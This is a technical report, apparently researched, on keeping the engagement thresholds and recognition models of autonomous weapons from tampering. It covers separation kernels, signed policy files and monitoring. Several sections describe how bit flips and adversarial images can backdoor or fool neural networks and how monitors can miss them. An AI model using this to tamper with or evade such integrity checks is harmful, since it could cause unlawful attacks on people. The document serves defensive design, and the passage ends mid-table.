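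Running a program on the weapon is probably the harder condition to meet. A drone's computer normally runs only software from the army and its suppliers, and an intruder who gets past that restriction may have simpler ways to change the threshold. An intruder would have more reason to flip bits if signed settings and separation blocked those simpler ways, or if a less trusted program, such as one for compressing video, shared memory with the targeting software. Nobody had seen OneFlip in real use when it was published, according to *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (Johnivan, 2025).

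Other experiments used models or hardware somewhat closer to those in a weapon. Small devices often run compact models with whole-number weights, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the one-bit backdoor to these models. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia graphics processors with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Nvidia also makes the Jetson Orin minicomputers found in Russian drones, but those use a different type of memory, LPDDR5, and only a test on them would show whether they have the same weakness.

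*ρHammer* (2025) acknowledges that newer hardware may be harder to attack, although it also presents a more effective version of Rowhammer for recent Intel processors. The researchers behind another attack, Phoenix, told The Hacker News (2025) that owners cannot update memory chips already in use, which will therefore stay vulnerable for many years. Weapons can stay in service for decades, as Patriot has, and outlast several generations of memory. The Phoenix researchers stopped the bit flips on their test systems by making the memory refresh its contents three times as often.

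An attacker can also change the program that runs the model instead of the model itself. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues made models fail by flipping a single bit in that program. Their attack, Frameflip, evaded all known defences, generally because these were designed to detect changes in the model. This is another reason for a weapon's checks to cover the program as well as the weights and the threshold.

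### Detecting and repairing changes

One defence is to calculate checksums over the weights while the model is running. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups and uses a secret key to calculate a two-bit checksum for each group. Whenever the processor fetches a group from main memory, the system recalculates that group's checksum and compares it with a protected copy on the chip. In attacks that flipped ten bits in ResNet-18, it detected an average of 9.6 flips. It added 0.58% to 1.83% to the running time, depending on how it grouped the weights, and needed 5.6 kilobytes of storage. A cyclic redundancy check, a common general-purpose checksum, would have added about 10% and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

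These times come from a simulation of small Arm processors. The detection rate understates how useful RADAR would be in a weapon, because finding even one of the ten flips is reason enough to hold fire. But RADAR concentrates on the bits that change an 8-bit weight most, and its designers tested it against attacks meant to ruin accuracy, so its results do not show how well it would detect a one-bit backdoor.

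RADAR can also repair a model by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. After an attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from almost 70% to 0.18%, this repair raised it to about 61%. A weapon should not keep using a repaired model, because the army approved the threshold for the original one. The paper also suggests stopping the system or letting a second one take over, which would be more suitable.

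Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair small numbers of flipped bits. It works well against accidental faults but is uncommon in consumer computers, and attackers can sometimes defeat it. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so on Intel servers with one manufacturer's DDR4 memory, and got a server to accept messages that the original key had not signed. A weapon that checks signed settings might have a similar weakness if it keeps its public key in ordinary working memory. Keeping the key in memory that nobody can rewrite would be safer.

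SANAI puts error correction inside the model. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues hide the error-correction bits in the less sensitive weights and use a secret key to scatter the protected weights among many small groups, so that an attacker cannot easily cause more errors in one group than the method can correct. In their test, flipping 500 chosen bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1% on a set of images in ten categories, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. The method needs no extra memory, and the checking circuit would add only 0.41% to the chip area.

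SANAI can protect at most about 48% of a model, because the extra bits needed to protect more do not fit in the remaining weights. The researchers also assume that bit flips occur only in the protected part, not in the weights that hold the hidden bits. This assumption is doubtful for a weapon, since an attacker who cannot read the hidden bits might still be able to damage them.

Another approach is to monitor the model's behaviour. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) designed hardware counters that record statistics about the activity in each layer of a network, and a small second model that classifies those statistics as normal or abnormal. Detection accuracy reached 98% on image models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. The monitoring made the models about 10% slower and increased energy use by less than 3%, and neither effect grows with the number of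 flipped bits.

An accuracy of 98% may be too low for a check that a weapon repeats many times. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of checks on an undamaged model. If the checks were independent, a weapon that ran 100 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Its designers could require several alarms in a row before the weapon enters its safe state, but a damaged model would then have more time to choose targets.

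Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues note that running two full copies of the model and comparing their results doubles the computation. If the copies disagree, the weapon can detect an error but cannot tell which copy is correct. A third copy allows a majority vote but roughly triples the original computation, which may be too much for a small drone. They consider redundancy useful against random faults but not against deliberate bit flips. For most weapons, keeping extra copies of the threshold and using checksums for the model probably makes more sense.

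Li, Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between periodic memory checks, and that more frequent checks take up processor time and memory bandwidth. If a weapon checks its memory once a minute and needs five seconds for an engagement, it could complete about a dozen engagements with a damaged model before the next check. It would be safer to check the threshold, program and weights after the weapon chooses a target and before it attacks. An air defence battery may not have time to check every weight at that point, so it would need a method like RADAR's, which checks the weights as the model uses them.

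### Changing the score

Scores can change even if the threshold and weights are intact. One way is through the number that rescales the model's raw output for calibration. A common formula for a model with two possible answers is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where z is the raw output and T is a stored number chosen during calibration. Take an invented model with T = 1.5 and an object with z = 2. The score is 0.79, well below a threshold of 0.95. If one exponent bit flips and T becomes 0.375, the same object scores 0.995 and the weapon may attack it. T therefore needs its own checksum and permitted range, just as the threshold does.

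An attacker may also be able to change the score without altering anything in the weapon. For comparison with their backdoor, Li, Meng and colleagues designed patterns to push any image towards a chosen label in an unaltered model. These succeeded on 29% to 56% of images, depending on the image set, compared with at least 99% after flipping a bit. However, an attacker using such patterns needs no access to the weapon's computer, and every integrity check would pass.

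A strict threshold might stop some of these attacks, since an image can get the wrong label with a low confidence score. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on models that make decisions about text, in which a confidence threshold of 0.85 limited hijacked decisions on some models and failed on others. An army would have to test its own image model with manipulated images at the approved threshold.

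The threshold, the program, the model's weights and the model's score each need protection, because any one of them can be wrong while the checks on the others pass. Memory checks can cover the first three. Protecting the score also requires a model that is hard to fool and, for some weapons, a second source of evidence, such as radar, that would not be affected by a pattern that fools the model.

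## The Little Bird helicopter: keeping intruders away from critical functions

Checks on a threshold or a model are programs, so an intruder who takes over the weapon's computer may be able to switch them off unless they are kept separate from the rest of its software. From 2012 to 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested this kind of separation on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Hired hackers controlled its camera software during a flight but could not affect how it flew.

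The tests concerned where the helicopter flew, not what it attacked, so they are only an analogy. However, the engineers also protected a stored limit on where it could fly, and that limit works much like an engagement threshold.

### The helicopter before the changes

Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the helicopter, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and handles the camera. The original mission computer ran one large program on Linux, a common operating system (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*). An intruder who breaks into any part of such a program can usually reach the rest.

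DARPA hired a red team led by Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team took control of a small quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight. The case study DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers were confident that Little Bird was immune to such attacks, but the team reached its flight computer. Klein and colleagues report that by 2013 the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

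### What a separation kernel does

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use the processor, memory and devices. A separation kernel divides one computer into compartments and allows only listed messages between them. HACMS used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code from an Australian research group. Engineers can configure seL4 as a separation kernel.

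The engineers first list each compartment, its memory and devices, and the messages it may send. When the computer starts, a small program reads the list and gives each compartment its permissions. A permission covers one thing, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what the compartment may do with it. The kernel stores the permissions itself, so programs can use them but cannot forge or edit them.

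The processor translates every memory address a program uses into a physical address, following tables that the kernel controls. If the camera compartment's tables have no entry for the mission software's memory, the camera software has no address it can use to write there.

The camera software can send data to the mission software only through the kernel. The kernel delivers the message if the camera compartment has permission to use that channel, and blocks it otherwise. The mission software can check any data it receives before using them.

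On Little Bird, the camera software ran on its own copy of Linux, in a compartment that the engineers expected intruders to take over. The mission, communication and encryption software ran in other compartments. The quadcopter had a similar design. Only its encryption compartment could pass commands to the flight computer, and it passed on only commands it could verify as coming from the ground station.

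Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first ran the existing software in a single compartment, which added no security. They then split it between several compartments and rewrote the critical parts as small separate programs. An army could adapt an existing weapon in the same way without changing most of its recognition software.

### What the testers could and could not reach

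HACMS had three 18-month phases, and the red team tested the vehicles at the end of each. In the first phase, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The red team again had six weeks and the full source code, but it could attack only by radio and did not get in.

In the second phase the researchers added seL4 and extended the work to Little Bird. The helicopter first flew with the kernel in the summer of 2015, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). This time the testers also received administrator's rights in the Linux compartment, so they could run any program there. Some of the testers in GAO's study had to gain roughly that level of access themselves. In six weeks the Little Bird and quadcopter testers neither got out of the compartment nor disrupted the flight of either aircraft. During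 one quadcopter flight they destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

In February 2017, Little Bird flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from its camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA describes a test with two pilots on board, which may have been a different flight.

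The helicopter's engineers had a mathematical proof about the kernel as well as evidence from failed attacks. The proof also covers attacks that nobody tried, and the tests checked whether its assumptions held on a real aircraft.

Some of those involved made stronger claims. DARPA says nobody has yet hacked the system. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer, whose company led the aircraft work, as saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker".

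The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained. Some were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme. Others arose because people who were not experts in the tools overestimated their protection.

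Little Bird's geofence, the stored limit on where it may fly, is the closest parallel to an engagement threshold. Before the final tests, the engineers added a program that overrides other software if the helicopter is about to leave its permitted area, and used seL4 to protect that program from tampering. Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS for DARPA, report that neither a disloyal maintainer loading malware nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave the area. But Draper Laboratory also reports a geofence violation on an unnamed aircraft. The cause was a specification that did not match what the designers wanted, so keeping intruders away from the limit could not have prevented it.

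### What the proof guarantees

A formal proof uses logic to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks the steps. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with the usual practice of patching a vehicle's software after someone discovers a vulnerability.

The central proof about seL4 compares its code with its specification. Let B(code) be the set of everything the code can do, and B(specification) the set of everything the specification allows. The proof shows that

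B(code) ⊆ B(specification),

which means that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. Any security property that holds for all the behaviour in the specification must therefore hold for the code too.

Researchers have proved two such properties that matter for a threshold. The first, integrity, means that a program can change data only if its permissions allow it. The second, authority confinement, means that no compartment can gain more permissions than the engineers' list allows. For some processors, the proofs extend to the machine code that the processor runs, so they would expose an error made by the compiler in translating the source code into machine code.

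seL4 was the first operating system with a proof of correctness down to its source code, according to Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*. The seL4 project says that no such errors have turned up in the proved code since researchers completed the proof in 2009. This is the developers' own record, but they also acknowledge defects in parts that the proofs do not cover, including versions for computers with several processor cores.

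### What the proof leaves out

The seL4 proofs hold only if the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code all work correctly, according to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the guarantee no longer applies.

Bit flips caused by an attacker would presumably void it too. The recognition software and the threshold may be stored in neighbouring cells of the same memory chip, and the kernel's address tables do not stop electrical interference between cells. Storing the threshold on a different chip would make such an attack much harder.

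Another assumption is that no device other than the main processor writes directly to memory, or that any such device behaves properly. This matters for an autonomous weapon because recognition models often run on graphics processors that access memory directly. Designers could add hardware that restricts which addresses the graphics processor can reach, or put the threshold on a separate small computer.

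A test of compilers shows how such assumptions can fail. Researchers reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, which had a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. In its proved middle section, the testers found none of the errors they had found in all the other compilers.

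The kernel's proof also does not cover mistakes inside a compartment. If a programmer reversed the comparison, so that the weapon attacked objects scoring below 0.95, seL4 would protect the faulty program as reliably as a correct one. It would also enforce a badly written list of permissions. June Andronick, one of seL4's developers, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that inappropriate claims about the proofs "could have serious consequences in real systems".

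### A compartment for the threshold

On an autonomous weapon, the camera software and recognition model could share a large compartment that the designers expect an intruder to take over. A small compartment would hold the policy file and the program that makes the final comparison between an object's score and the threshold. The large compartment could send the small one messages containing an object's type and score, but could not write to its memory. Only the small compartment could send the command to attack.

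An intruder who controls the recognition compartment cannot lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.60 or replace the comparison. The intruder also cannot bypass the comparison if the recognition compartment has no other connection to the weapon's trigger. Malware in a camera or in an update to the recognition software would face the same restrictions.

But the intruder can report a bus as a military truck with a score of 0.99. The threshold compartment can reject an impossible score, such as 1.4, but cannot tell whether a score of 0.99 has been falsified. Similarly, an intruder in Little Bird's camera compartment could do no worse than send incorrect data to the mission software.

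A threshold is harder to enforce than a geofence because the confidence score comes from the recognition model itself, whereas a helicopter can get its position from a receiver that the camera software does not control. If an intruder controls the model, a threshold of 0.95 may not prevent any false engagements, even if the threshold itself is well protected.

The other limits in the policy file would still be useful. If the threshold compartment had its own clock and a separate position receiver, it could block attacks outside the permitted time and area, whatever scores it received. It could also count engagements, so if the policy allowed two per mission, forged scores could cause at most two false engagements. The list of target types would help less, because the type also comes from the recognition model.

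An intruder could also send low scores for everything, so that the weapon attacked nothing, and separation does not prevent this.

The calibration number T should also go in the threshold compartment. This would protect it from tampering and software errors in the recognition compartment, although an intruder there could still forge the raw output.

The army also needs a way to load new policy files, and the threshold compartment should accept only those with a valid digital signature. But a captor or dishonest maintainer might replace all the software, including the kernel. The main proof about seL4 applies only once the computer has loaded the kernel correctly, and HACMS generally did not consider attackers with physical access. The weapon would therefore need another safeguard to check the software as it starts.

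### Cost, speed and older hardware

Proving seL4 correct took far more work than writing it. Klein and colleagues put the design and programming at two person-years and the proofs at 18. The total of 20 is 3.3 times the six person-years that a comparable kernel without proofs required. Fisher and colleagues give 11 person-years for the original proof of correctness, plus nine for improving the tools. Klein and colleagues' 18 person-years include later proofs but apparently not the general work on tools.

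seL4 compares better with conventional high-security certification. Klein and colleagues estimate that certifying a kernel of this size at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme, would take more than 45.9 person-years. A chart by Heiser (2020), another of seL4's developers, puts the cost per line of code at $100 to $150 for the kernel without proofs, apparently about $400 for seL4, and $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial kernel. At $400 a line, seL4's 8,700 lines would have cost about $3.5 million. All these comparisons come from people with an interest in seL4's success.

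An army would not have to repeat that work for each weapon. Klein and colleagues say the proof effort for a new system falls to person-weeks if its security depends mainly on the separation of its compartments. That figure does not include dividing up and rewriting the weapon's existing software, which could well take more work. Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability* gives an early estimate of $60 million over four years for HACMS, but this covered new tools and several vehicles, so it is a poor guide to the cost of converting one weapon.

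Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. A 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Boeing's engineers managed without being experts, but the red team found that some users overestimated their protection, which suggests that an expert should at least review the finished design.

Speed is a weaker objection. In one standard test, seL4 needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message, about 10% more than the 206 needed by a kernel without proofs. A weapon that scored 300 objects a second and sent a message for each would use about 68,000 cycles a second, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the capacity of a processor that runs a billion cycles a second. Running the recognition software in a virtual machine, as Little Bird's engineers did with the camera software, might slow it down more. Test pilots noticed no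 difference in how the helicopter handled, but that does not show how fast a recognition model would run.

Older hardware is a more serious problem. seL4 needs a processor that can translate and restrict memory addresses, and the HACMS researchers replaced even the quadcopter's original chip with a slightly more powerful one. The seL4 project now has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every property holds on every model. If an old weapon's computer is unsuitable, adding a small modern one between the recognition system and the trigger may be easier than replacing everything.

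### How far such kernels have reached military systems

DARPA intended HACMS for weapons as well as unmanned vehicles and satellites, according to its programme page. In the third phase, researchers studied how to apply the tools to small ground robots, military transport vehicles, ship control systems, satellites and networked weapon systems. Some studies included a demonstration on part of the system, while others produced only a report.

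DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that parts of the US government and the defence industry have adopted them. It does not say whether those satellites and trucks entered service with seL4, or name any weapon that uses the kernel to protect its targeting settings. The seL4 project reports more than a decade of continuous use, but this includes use in civilian systems. Armies may also keep such details secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how many weapons in 2025 and 2026 have this protection.

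## A design for signed settings kept apart from the targeting software

A separation kernel like the one on Little Bird could stop an intruder who has broken into the recognition software from reaching the engagement threshold. But an army sometimes needs to change the threshold, so the weapon also needs a way to distinguish approved changes from unapproved ones. The design would combine signed policy files, a permitted range for the threshold, attestation and a log of changes. It could borrow from two earlier attempts to separate permission to use force from the means of using it: the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, and the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed between 2007 and 2009.

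### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. American laboratories developed the first ones in the early 1960s, after congressional inspectors found a single young sentry guarding working American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. The device was originally called a "prescribed action link", but officials chose "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to commanders, who worried that a lock might stop them from using a weapon when ordered.

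That worry reflects a real conflict. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders speak of an "always/never rule", meaning that the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Each extra lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but the lock may break or its code may not arrive. American officials set numerical standards for both halves of the rule. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. For the "always" half, US Strategic Command defines a measure for the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) explains. An army should likewise measure how often its autonomous weapons accept an unapproved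 threshold and how often they refuse an approved one.

The codes for American land-based missiles come from outside the launch crew. An officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* says that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command provide them. The officer compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol, because launching it takes a further step. Likewise, the people who approve an engagement threshold should not be the ones who launch the weapon, and the crew should be unable to create its own approvals.

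Nuclear weapons also have a two-person rule, under which nobody may have access to a weapon alone. Each of the two must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. If the same rule applied to changing an engagement threshold, a second approver who didn't understand error rates would not satisfy it, even if he were honest.

A lock can also be in place and protect very little. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force used a code of eight zeros for its strategic missiles from 1962 to 1977. The Pentagon told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). A 1973 Minuteman manual does tell crews to normally leave the code switches at eight zeros, but that may have been only the switches' resting position. If Blair was right,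 people who cared more about missiles always launching when ordered than about preventing unauthorised launches had quietly removed most of the protection, much as staff at Petro Rabigh did by leaving keys in PROGRAM.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's governor was a program between a robot's behaviour software and its weapons. The behaviour software could propose an attack, and the governor would block it unless the attack met a separate set of stored rules. Some of these rules prohibited attacks, for example near a hospital, and others specified which targets the mission required the robot to attack. The robot could fire only if it had identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applied and at least one mission rule required the attack. It also had to choose a weapon and a firing position that kept harm to civilians within set limits.

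For each type of object, the governor compared a certainty value with a minimum chosen before the mission, which is very close to an engagement threshold. Rules from the laws of war were in a long-term store that nobody could change without permission from two people, and the rules for a particular mission were in a short-term store. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside its permitted area. The behaviour software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the fighters were in a cemetery.

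Arkin mainly aimed to prevent unlawful attacks and make people accept responsibility, not to resist intruders. The governor also got its certainty values from the robot's perception software, so it could not have detected false values any better than a threshold compartment could.

An override is the weak point of any such design because it creates an official way round the rules. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) let one operator immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin compares this to a big red button that says "don't shoot". To make the robot fire against its rules, two people must each send a coded authorisation, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The robot first shows which rules the attack would break, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The system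 then reports the override to higher authorities, including lawyers in the US military and international bodies.

Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using the override to fire, and thought that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". Without it, the system could only make mistakes by not firing. That is a good reason to leave it out of a weapon that hunts trucks, though not necessarily out of one that intercepts missiles. A superior is also a doubtful choice for the second person, because he may be under the same pressure to find targets as the operator, as the officers described in their accounts of Lavender.

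Their table of overrides contains a more technical problem. An override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override,

where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of the two is true. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. If an ambulance then drives into view and the governor withdraws its own permission, the override reverses that decision too, and the result is permission to fire. The two-person requirement might prevent this in a finished system, but it is safer to use a stop command that always wins:

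final permission = governor's permission AND NOT stop.

The 2009 software only partly implemented the component that handles approvals and overrides. To test the software, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the test did not show whether real operators would read them.

### One change from request to launch

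In an invented example, an army has drones that hunt trucks. Version 41 of their policy file sets the engagement threshold at 0.97, within a permitted range of 0.90 to 0.99. The drones have been ignoring trucks under camouflage nets, so their unit's commander asks for a threshold of 0.95 in one area for 72 hours.

Whoever requests the change has to give a reason and the error rate at the new value. Test staff run the current model on labelled images from similar terrain, including netted trucks and civilian lorries, and report how many of each score above 0.95. The request then goes to two approvers. Approver A is an officer at a higher headquarters and has a legal adviser. Approver B works for the test organisation and does not take orders from A.

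Each approver has a secret key on a separate device that can sign files but never releases the key. The device has its own screen, which shows the threshold, area and expiry time before the approver signs. Without that screen, an intruder who controls the approver's laptop might display a threshold of 0.95 while sending a file with 0.60 for signature.

Both approvers agree and sign the whole of version 42. When the crew loads it, a program in the drone's threshold compartment checks every entry, using a security chip that other software can't rewrite.

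| Entry | Value in version 42 | The drone refuses the file if |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Approvers A and B | Either signature is missing or invalid |
| Version | 42 | The drone has already accepted a higher version |
| Weapons | Serial numbers of 12 drones | Its own number is not listed |
| Recognition model | Hash of model 7 | Its model has a different hash |
| Target type and area | Military trucks, 20 km by 20 km | Either exceeds the drone's built-in limits |
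| Expiry | 72 hours after signing | That time has passed |
| Calibration number T | 1.5 | T is outside its own permitted range |
| Threshold | 0.95 | It is below 0.90 or above 0.99 |

Version 42 passes, so the security chip raises its counter of the highest accepted version from 41 to 42. The counter can never go down.

The counter matters because an old file still has genuine signatures. Suppose a maintainer finds version 38, which allowed the same drones a threshold of 0.92 in open desert. That value is within the permitted range, and although the file has expired, someone might get round that by setting the drone's clock back. The drone still rejects version 38 because it has already accepted version 42. If the army wants to return to 0.92, the approvers have to review it again and sign a new version. The drone should also limit how far the version number can jump, because accepting a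 file numbered 4,000,000 by mistake would make it reject every ordinary update afterwards.

An enemy might instead block a new file, so that the drones keep using a looser threshold that the army has withdrawn. The counter doesn't help here because the drones have not received the newer version, but the expiry time limits the problem by making version 42 stop working after three days, whether or not anything replaces it.

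Two days later, the commander is short of targets and asks for a threshold of 0.60. Both approvers are tired and sign version 43. Its signatures are valid, its version number is higher, it lists the right drones and model, and it has not expired. The drone still rejects it because 0.60 is below 0.90. Version 42 stays in force, and the rejection appears in a log that people outside the unit read.

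The lower limit must be in the program that enforces the threshold, because the approvers could change it along with the threshold if it were in the policy file. Changing it in the program requires new software, new tests and a visit to a depot. Under the formula for choosing a threshold, the range of permitted thresholds lets the approvers treat a false engagement as 9 to 99 times as bad as a missed target.

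Before launch, the crew requests an attestation from the drone. Their device sends a random number, and the security chip returns a signed record containing that number, the policy version and the hashes of the policy file, the program and the model. The random number shows that the record is new, so an intruder cannot pass off one from before the tampering. The crew compares the hashes with a list from the approvers, not from the unit's own planning laptop. The drone also will not arm while its write-protection switch, which is similar to the key switch at Petro Rabigh, is open.

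### Checks in flight and the log

After launch, the threshold compartment checks its copy of the policy again before every attack. It confirms that the threshold is still correct and within the range, that the drone is in the permitted area and that the policy has not expired. It also checks the program and model. For checking expiry, a clock that the crew sets before launch and that only moves forward is safer than satellite time, because an enemy may be able to fake satellite signals.

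Each request, approval, loaded file and refusal becomes an entry in the log. To make edits visible, the software calculates a hash for each entry from its text and the hash of the entry before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁).

If someone rewrites entry 17 to show 0.95 instead of 0.92, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate these hashes, so the drone and the approvers' computers must regularly send the latest hash to a reader outside the unit. The edited log will then not match the hash the reader holds. Someone could still delete the log, but the deletion would be noticed.

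If the drone explodes on its target, the outside reader will have its settings from before launch but not the scores it gave to the objects it attacked. An army that wants to investigate false engagements would need a drone with an antenna, so that it could transmit a short record before impact.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A weapon with correct settings may also have to stop attacking when its sensors or communications fail. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, considers what should happen when they recover. In an article that the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, published on 19 August 2026, he describes an attack drone that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up its permission to attack. It then receives one good position, or the link returns for a moment. If its software treats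 recovery as the reverse of failure, the drone immediately regains full permission to attack.

If the weapon regained a permission as soon as conditions improved, an enemy could influence when it may attack by switching a jammer on and off. The weapon might also alternate rapidly between attacking and holding fire. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon loses a permission as soon as a required condition fails, but regains it only after one or more safeguards are met: the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent sensor has confirmed it, or an operator has approved.

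For example, a hypothetical drone might lose permission to attack when its position error exceeds 20 metres, and regain it only after the error has stayed below 10 metres for 30 seconds. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid constantly switching the heating on and off. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a control theory result that explains why the waiting time matters. A system that switches between several stable modes can become unstable if it switches too fast, but it remains stable if it stays in each mode long enough on average.

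Oktenli's rule applies a familiar engineering practice to permission to attack. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one becomes risky. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) recommends returning control to the complex controller only when the risk is much lower than the level that triggered the takeover, so that the system does not switch back and forth.

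He also wants each permission to depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose a drone gets permission to attack a truck based on model 7, policy version 42 and a particular track. If the model, policy, track or navigation data change before it fires, the permission lapses and the drone has to check again. Without this rule, it might attack under policy version 43 with permission it got under version 42. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) suggests a similar rule for groups of software agents. When they resume work, they should reject approvals issued before a restriction.

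An enemy could jam continuously and create an area where the weapon can't attack. Oktenli answers this objection by saying that the enemy is already jamming, and that keeping full permission "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. Designers should instead decide before the mission what a weapon may still do with poor data. A drone that may no longer attack might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It could also keep permission to attack certain types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

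This answer is convincing about false engagements but only partly answers the objection. If the drone needs 30 seconds of good data, an enemy can block its attacks indefinitely by jamming for one second in every 20. The drone would have permission 95% of the time if it recovered immediately, and 70% of the time if a second sensor allowed recovery after five seconds. Slow recovery therefore makes it easier for an enemy to create safe areas, unless the weapon has evidence that the jammer can't affect.

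Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every weapon. A short-range defence system under heavy attack needs a different rule from a drone near civilians. He wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions over time while they jam it, to see whether permission returns too early. His article is an argument and reports no such test. In November, *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (Oktenli, 2026) turned to the related problem of AI-assisted planning by army staffs.

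After an integrity check fails, a weapon should never regain permission just because time has passed. Thirty seconds of good navigation is evidence that jamming has stopped, but waiting thirty seconds gives no evidence about who changed a threshold. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes that software agents halt when authority is undefined and then follow a set procedure to rebuild it. On a weapon, that procedure should include reloading the approved file and performing a new attestation, usually on the ground.

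### Safeguards and routes of attack

The next table rates the safeguards against the main ways of making a weapon attack the wrong things. "Stops" means the weapon will not act on the change if the safeguard works, "limits" means the safeguard reduces the harm or blocks some versions of the attack, and "shows" means people can discover it.

| Safeguard | Edited threshold | Old signed file | Altered program | Bit flip in flight | Bad threshold, both approvers sign | False scores |
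|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures | Stops | – | – | – | – | – |
| Permitted range | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | – |
| Version counter | – | Stops | – | – | – | – |
| Expiry | – | Limits | – | – | Limits | – |
| Signed software, checked at start-up | – | – | Stops | – | – | Limits |
| Separation | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | – |
| Attestation before launch | Shows | Shows | Shows | – | – | – |
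| Checks before each attack | Stops | – | Limits | Stops most | – | – |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Log with outside copy | Shows | Shows | – | – | Shows | – |

Because an altered program can ignore a correctly signed policy file, the security chip must also check the program's own signature when the drone starts. The same check blocks a recognition program that someone has replaced in storage, but it does not stop an intruder who breaks into the approved program after startup.

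False scores are the hardest to deal with, because the threshold compartment cannot detect them. The other limits in the policy file reduce the harm, but preventing it requires a better model or a second sensor.

### Stolen keys and dishonest approvers

A thief with one approver's key cannot produce a valid policy file. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of both being stolen that year is one in 10,000. But the thefts may well not be independent, because one dishonest supplier or one badly guarded office could expose both keys. The army should therefore keep the keys in different places, under different managers and preferably on devices from different manufacturers.

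Requiring signatures from two specific people also makes approvals slow. If each approver is unreachable 10% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. An army could instead appoint five approvers and accept signatures from any two.

| Rule | At least two people available | At least two keys stolen in a year |
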